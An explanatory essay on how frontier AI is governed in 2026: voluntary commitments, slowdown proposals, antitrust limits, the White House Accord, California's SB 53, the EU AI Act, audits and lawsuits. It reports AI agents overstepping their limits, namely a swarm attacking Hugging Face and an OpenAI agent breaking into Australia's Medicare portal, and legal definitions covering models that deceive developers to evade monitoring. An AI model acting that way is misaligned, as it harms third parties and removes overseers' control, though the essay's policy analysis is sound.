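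Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, replied to this kind of pessimism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agreed that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but argued that the outcome depends on conditions that people can change. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, if they all gain a lot from cooperating, and if they all lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and gains little by cheating when others cooperate.

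"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", a 2019 paper from OpenAI, suggested correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, opening more of AI development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. A developer that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless may cut corners only to keep up with them. In that case, credible information about the rivals could be enough to change its behaviour.

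By these criteria, conditions in 2026 are mixed. The attack on Hugging Face made the shared danger easier to see, and outside evaluators are beginning to provide scrutiny. But if only one company cheated, it could still gain a great deal, because customers and investors quickly move to whoever has the best model.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. It said it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

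The race model supports this reasoning. A leader that knows its closest follower will drop out has time to take every precaution. The promise would also let the two companies combine their computing power and safety research when these mattered most.

It is almost impossible to say when OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies. OpenAI decides whether the rival has the right values and is careful enough, and how likely it is to succeed. In a close race, two companies might each think they were nearest to AGI, and then neither would have to help the other. "Assisting" could mean anything from giving advice to handing over staff and data centres.

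OpenAI has never announced that the condition has been met. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate because its founders are concerned about safety and it has higher revenue, although revenue is poor evidence of how close a company is to AGI. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the directors who had just dismissed Altman had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a merger, and that he had declined. The directors do not appear to have presented the proposal as an application of the Charter.

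People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman's November 2026 post now favours "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with common safety standards. This is more realistic than expecting a company valued at over a trillion dollars to give way to a rival. It also means that the Charter's promise is unlikely to influence anyone's plans much.

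### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks, and reporting what the models can and cannot do. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

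In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept these commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the question described.

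The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, which corresponds to 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

OpenAI's score is good, but it measures what the company disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they may have had good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies with no points for weight security hardly develop models, so that commitment made little sense for them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their commitments. The study does show that, more than a year after the first companies signed, the public often could not tell whether they had kept them.

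It is also hard to know what the commitments changed. OpenAI had hired outside experts to look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before it signed, so it would have earned some of its points without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each signatory's business, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, including developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

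Twelve companies published frameworks, some of them late, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues later gave these frameworks low scores. The Seoul promise had some effect, because several of the companies had published nothing comparable before. But each company could set and change its own limits. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, the other signatories had no way to hold it to the Seoul text.

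*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among them. Rost included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. His ratings are one person's judgement, but the record since 2023 gives little reason to disagree with his assessment of voluntary commitments.

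### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry feared strict new laws. In the late 1980s the main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice on pollution, accidents and relations with local communities. Members had to commit to the programme, but in its early years the association did not have outsiders check their performance or expel companies that did badly.

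*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, companies can use membership to improve their reputation while doing little to reduce their pollution.

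Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later confirmed the disappointing results on pollution, but estimated in 2013 that Responsible Care had reduced accidents at members' plants by more than half. A likely explanation is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while people elsewhere suffer most of the harm from pollution. Companies may keep a voluntary promise quite well if breaking it would mainly hurt themselves.

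By the same reasoning, AI companies should do fairly well at preventing failures that drive customers away, such as a model that misreports its own work. They have less reason to prevent harm to strangers or to society. The comparison has limits, since an AI company that caused a famous disaster could lose everything. But outsiders have no AI equivalent of the factory emissions data that King and Lenox used, which companies were legally required to report.

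### The calls for a common slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

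Amodei thinks that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes that extra time would be more useful with today's models, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common safety standards and limits on the speed of development among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed itself only to embedding evaluators.

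Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, also endorsed the call. But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies understand pacing this way, it would do little about models that help build their successors inside the company.

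Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the call but did not support it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but it does not cover the attack in July, whose victim was another company, or dangers that appear before a model has customers. Meta's position also matters because companies that agree to slow down are at a greater disadvantage if a large rival does not join them.

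Smaller companies suspected the leaders' motives. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. How far his suspicion is justified depends on the rule. Expensive compulsory safeguards would favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford them. A limit on capability would affect the leaders first and let the others catch up.

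OpenAI then tried to work out what such a limit might be. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expected him to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, but he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

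OpenAI published some scores as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He did not propose this projected range as the limit.

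The scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so other companies cannot place their models on the same scale. A common limit would need a test that every developer can run, using text that none of them has trained on. Pachocki accepts that developers would need to combine several measures.

Altman and Brockman proposed raising the limits as safety techniques improve, and argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. By early December the companies had announced no agreement on a limit. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation on 30 November because he had concluded that only a law could make all companies comply.

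Amodei still thinks good practices can spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Competition for staff can plausibly spread a practice that researchers like and that is easy to adopt, but it seems much less likely to spread a long delay.

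### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slowdown. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see a pacing agreement as a way to restrict output or slow innovation, and that exceptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

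The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That makes it fairly safe for OpenAI to warn Anthropic about a flaw its agents have exploited. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. More general guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

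Lawyers disagree about whether safety would be a good defence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output overall. He also thinks it would qualify for the rule that lets companies restrict competition where a legitimate joint project requires it. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only later at its purpose. Bergmayer thinks the companies should have developed safety procedures together and treated any delay as a consequence.

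The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an association cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that they still compete on price and quality, and that they delay only models that fail a safety test.

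German carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated a common safety standard as a maximum. An agreement that left each company free to be more careful would be easier to defend.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Both positions may be right, because talking about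 safety requires much less legal protection than agreeing when to release a model.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that a company asking for both regulation and an exemption sounded as if it was "moat-digging", or protecting itself from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any laboratory that had concerns. The department can also review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it.

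Even a favourable answer would not protect the companies from private lawsuits. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement to slow development reduces the value of what they pay for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it among themselves. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several chief executives can publicly support the same idea without one. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have a strong reason to advise against anything more definite than public support. Congress could remove this risk by passing an exemption from antitrust law.

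### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta could sign without changing its view of a slowdown, because the Accord covers how companies supervise their models and sets no limit on how fast they develop them.

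Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of supervision. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and tries to keep them from entering other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and has any problems fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer, and oversees the fixes.

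The Accord makes some progress compared with 2023 by covering training as well as release and by giving an outsider a regular part in checking the work. However, each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories have not adopted a common method of testing. They have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they might still agree on one.

OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and monitored its models during training, and it added outside evaluators in November. The Accord may matter more for signatories with weaker supervision. It could also help OpenAI if rivals have to take on some of the burdens OpenAI already bears.

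On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review whether they are complying.

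A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is easy to verify, unlike many of the promises made in 2023. Unless the companies publish the auditors' findings, it will be harder to tell whether an auditor sees enough to find problems and whether the company fixes them. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The president announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report should appear around the companies' last deadline. The administration could use the report to say which companies kept their promises, but it has not said it will, and the Accord specifies no penalty for companies that break their promises.

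## Laws and outside inspection

Unlike the White House Accord, some laws already carry penalties. California has been able to seek fines from developers that break their own published safety rules since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August. Under both systems, each developer writes its own safety framework, which the law requires it to publish and follow.

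Legislators let developers write their own frameworks because developers know far more about frontier models than legislators do. A statute that prescribed particular tests could be out of date before it took effect, while a developer can revise its framework in weeks. But a regulator can then enforce only what the company chose to write. Prosecutors can use exact promises against a company more easily than vague ones, so its lawyers have a reason to take out the figures and deadlines that outsiders would find most useful.

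### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the act that protects some whistleblowers, is mainly about disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

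A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the dangers of internal use. The act sets no standard for any of these, so a developer that rarely consults outsiders could comply by describing the few times it does. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

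When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on risks from internal use of its models. These reports are confidential, but they give officials some information about internal use, the stage of development that outsiders know least about.

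Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million of revenue about every 13 minutes, so the embarrassment of losing such a case would probably worry the company more than the fine.

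Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators then narrowed its successor, SB 53, to meet objections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

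The narrower definition of a "critical safety incident" limits what developers must report. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after the developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

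The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on the fourth definition. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice, but a break-in at another company seems worth reporting in either case.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, more power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the European market.

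It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's general requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. A developer that refuses must convince the Commission by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission their full safety framework and a report on each model, though they may publish only summaries. Under the Code, they should also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

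The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. A company may therefore avoid most of these duties for a model it uses only for its own research in California, even if that model helps to build the next one that Europeans use.

### OpenAI's policy as a legal document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU. OpenAI made its American operating company responsible for complying in California and an Irish subsidiary responsible in Europe. The Irish subsidiary's directors have their own duty to oversee the risks the framework covers.

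The law made OpenAI consider smaller disasters than those covered by its Preparedness Framework. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document otherwise borrows heavily from the framework. For example, its second and third tiers for cyber offence closely match the framework's High and Critical levels.

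But the legal document omits the instruction to halt development when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI promises only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The document also doesn't tie each tier to particular safeguards. For example, a model reaches the second tier for "loss of control" if, among other things, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, but the document doesn't specify what OpenAI must then do. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. The European Code expects outside evaluators, but OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, though the fuller version held by the Commission could go further.

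These omissions affect what California can punish. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. If OpenAI continued to develop a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it could argue that it had broken only an internal policy. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, or could sue over a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the documents separate, since the Preparedness Framework is partly experimental, but the separation makes its strictest promise one of the hardest to enforce.

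### Independent audits

Other states have begun to go beyond disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In Illinois, SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check internal records to see whether a company kept to what it published, which customers and journalists can't.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an earlier analysis that the state had planned to wait until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Two other California measures deal with auditors. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that would verify how developers manage risk, and AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors.

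The most obvious problem is that a company may choose and pay its own auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his state was considering how to prevent this conflict of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the problem is serious and that better rules can reduce it. Factories there had been hiring their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories to be randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to random checks. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal standard. The factories also reduced their pollution.

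A state could copy these arrangements for AI fairly easily, but the measurements would be harder to copy. An inspector can test a chimney again, but no equivalent test shows whether a model is safe. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure. This makes it difficult to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but it is less of an obstacle to checking facts, such as whether monitoring was running during a test.

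### Evaluators without a veto

Outside groups already test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers. One such group, METR, relies mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. The developer decides how much METR sees. For METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI provided the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

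The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it depends less on private goodwill. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and models that rarely refused requests. This access lets testers examine one layer of protection at a time. But no British law requires developers to submit their models or allows the institute to stop a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has similar voluntary agreements covering national security risks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

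The embedded evaluators that Amodei called for would work inside a company for longer. They could watch training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began, instead of getting a finished model shortly before release. Their contracts determine what they may see and publish, and no law gives them a veto.

An evaluator that can't veto a release can still have influence if the company can't stop it from publishing its findings. OpenAI would find it awkward to release a model the day after METR had publicly advised against it. If OpenAI can edit or delay the report, the evaluator is more like a consultant. The right to publish, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker, therefore matters at least as much as deep access.

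### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia showed what can go wrong when nobody has to report an incident. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

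| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

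OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before reporting it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to give even partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is an argument for treating companies that report their own mistakes less harshly than those that hide them.

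If SB 53's 15-day limit had run from 12 August, it would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent the email. But the limit probably would not have applied, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Even if it had applied, OpenAI would have reported to a California office, which has no duty to warn a foreign government. A useful law would require developers to tell the victim as well as the regulator.

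Any time limit that starts when the company discovers an incident has another weakness, since a company that doesn't look may never discover it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, while searching old records in response to the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on this review. A less careful developer could save the money by not searching, and so have nothing to report. Legislators could require companies to keep and regularly search records of what their agents do.

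The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Officials rated the incident as low-impact, so it reached the most senior levels slowly. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments can have their own reasons to keep a breach quiet, and a fixed publication date would bind them as well.

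Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has told the inquiry it would welcome one. Kwon said the company now notifies affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Immediate notification is an improvement, but it is another promise OpenAI could withdraw.

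### Older laws and the courts

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relying on broader and much older legal ideas than those in SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also claimed that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

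The suit could change more than a fine under SB 53 would. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

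General laws cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. But courts act after the harm, often years later, and a judge may have to decide technical questions about monitoring without an agreed standard. Companies also can't easily tell beforehand what nuisance law requires of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces consumer law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, citing Reuters, describes the investigation as the first formal US enforcement inquiry to focus on the dangers of autonomous AI agents. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers about safety. Its authority under consumer law is less clear when an agent attacks a business that never bought anything from the agent's developer.

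### Permission before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission before going ahead, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The regulator could refuse permission to release a model or to train one. SB 53 requires no such permission, so a developer may go ahead unless it breaks a rule.

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, National Law Review reported. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. The executive order that followed on 2 June was much weaker. It asked for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

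A licence for release would not have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, because both happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. A licence for training might have, if its conditions had included better isolation during tests. But the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't yet exist, using forecasts from a company that has sometimes underestimated what its models could do. The regulator could reasonably ask about what the developer decides in advance, such as network access, monitoring and who can stop the run. Refusing a licence because of the model's predicted abilities would be much harder to justify.

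Licensing also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. Requiring licences only above a high compute or revenue threshold would exempt small developers, but it would not help a company just above the threshold catch up with OpenAI.

### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026. It had not blocked state AI laws either. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, and a second attempt to ban them, through a defence bill, also failed.

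President Trump then turned to executive power. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal regulation overrides some state laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

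However, pressure can weaken a state law even without that authority. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before a court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. A draft from June required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The government could withdraw the licence of an auditor who did poor work. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns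 for this kind of verification, wanted officials to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expected the laws in California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized". For Illinois, this could mean replacing yearly audits with more frequent ones. But the federal auditing rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

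The Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to overcome a veto by Trump. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so the state laws are likely to remain the main binding rules on American developers in 2027.

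### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for stricter regulation than any of these state laws impose. He proposed a government agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for independent audits.

But OpenAI has often lobbied against legal controls on AI. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as "high-risk". In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

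OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, but lawmakers may not have distinguished much between him and the company.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI proposed that California accept compliance with the European Code or a federal agreement in place of its own rules. Legislators partly met this request, since the state may let developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had sponsored the bill, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena for his private messages about it. OpenAI said it was trying to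 find out whether Musk was backing some of its critics.

On 9 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. This is a real change from 2025, when it preferred voluntary arrangements with the federal government. The call also fits OpenAI's older preference for one national standard, which large technology companies generally share because it saves them from following different rules in each state. Trahan's new bill would test how far the change goes, because it would let states keep stricter laws. OpenAI could accept that if it mainly wants effective rules, but would oppose it if it mainly wants uniform ones.

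### Capture and delay

When a company asks for regulation, critics often suspect that it wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Altman's licensing proposal invited that suspicion. SB 53 gives less reason for suspicion because it spares smaller companies most of the duties. A regulator may also come to depend on the industry for staff and information, and begin to see problems as the industry does. This is a serious risk in AI because few people outside the companies have worked with the strongest models.

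In California, industry influence has so far mostly weakened the law. Companies and trade groups got smaller fines, fewer reportable incidents and no audits, rather than a licensing system that kept newcomers out. Opposing regulation because industry might capture it would do nothing about this influence, which works just as well through a veto or an amendment.

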